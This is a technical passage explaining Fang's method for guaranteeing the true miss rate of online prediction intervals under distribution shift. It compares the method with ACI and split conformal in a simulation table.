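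Fang proves this in general for numerical outcomes. If a method issues a finite interval at some step, there is another process with exactly the same distribution up to that point in which the next outcome almost certainly falls outside the interval. Only an infinite interval avoids this risk. The same holds for a classifier's set of labels, since any set that omits a label will miss if that label suddenly becomes the true one.

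A guarantee can still cover the average, because one failure among τ intervals raises the average miss rate by at most 1/τ. Fang aims to control the true miss rate, which is the running average of the probability of a miss given the past. ACI controls only the observed number of misses, which can be low by luck. Fang adds the margin of a confidence sequence to the count of misses and runs the ACI update on this higher total, with a reserve for a sudden failure. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true miss rate then never exceeds α under any shift.

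Because of the reserve, the method must start with infinite intervals. At a 5% target, no method with this guarantee can reliably issue a finite interval in the first 19 steps, since a single certain miss would put the average above 5%. Fang's main version starts issuing finite intervals after about 310 steps.

Fang simulated 10,000 steps with sudden changes after steps 4,000 and 7,000, using a target miss rate of 5%. The table shows each method's highest true miss rate (the median over 500 runs) and its intervals after the second change. The last two rows are versions of Fang's method with different targets.

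| Method | Highest running average | Highest average over 500 steps | Infinite intervals | Median width of finite intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, recent data | 7.9% | 27.9% | 0% | 13.2 |
| ACI | 5.9% | 7.5% | 2% | 14.8 |
| Fang, running average | 3.9% | not reported | 3% | 15.1 |
| Fang, 500-step average | not reported | 0.1% | 96% | 18.7 |

After the start, controlling the running average made intervals only about 2% wider than ACI's. But a bad week can go unnoticed in the running average, as it can in the running risk. Guaranteeing the average over the last 500 steps led to infinite intervals 96% of the time. Fang shows that more data doesn't solve this problem when the window has a fixed length, and recommends either windows that grow with the record or a limited monitoring period.

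Guaranteeing coverage for the next prediction interval requires an assumption about how much the distribution can change in one step. If the total variation distance between the current and next distributions is at most 0.05, coverage can fall by at most 5 percentage points, so an interval with 95% coverage now will have at least 90% at the next step. The 0.05 limit has to come from knowledge of the process that generates the data, since past data can't confirm it.
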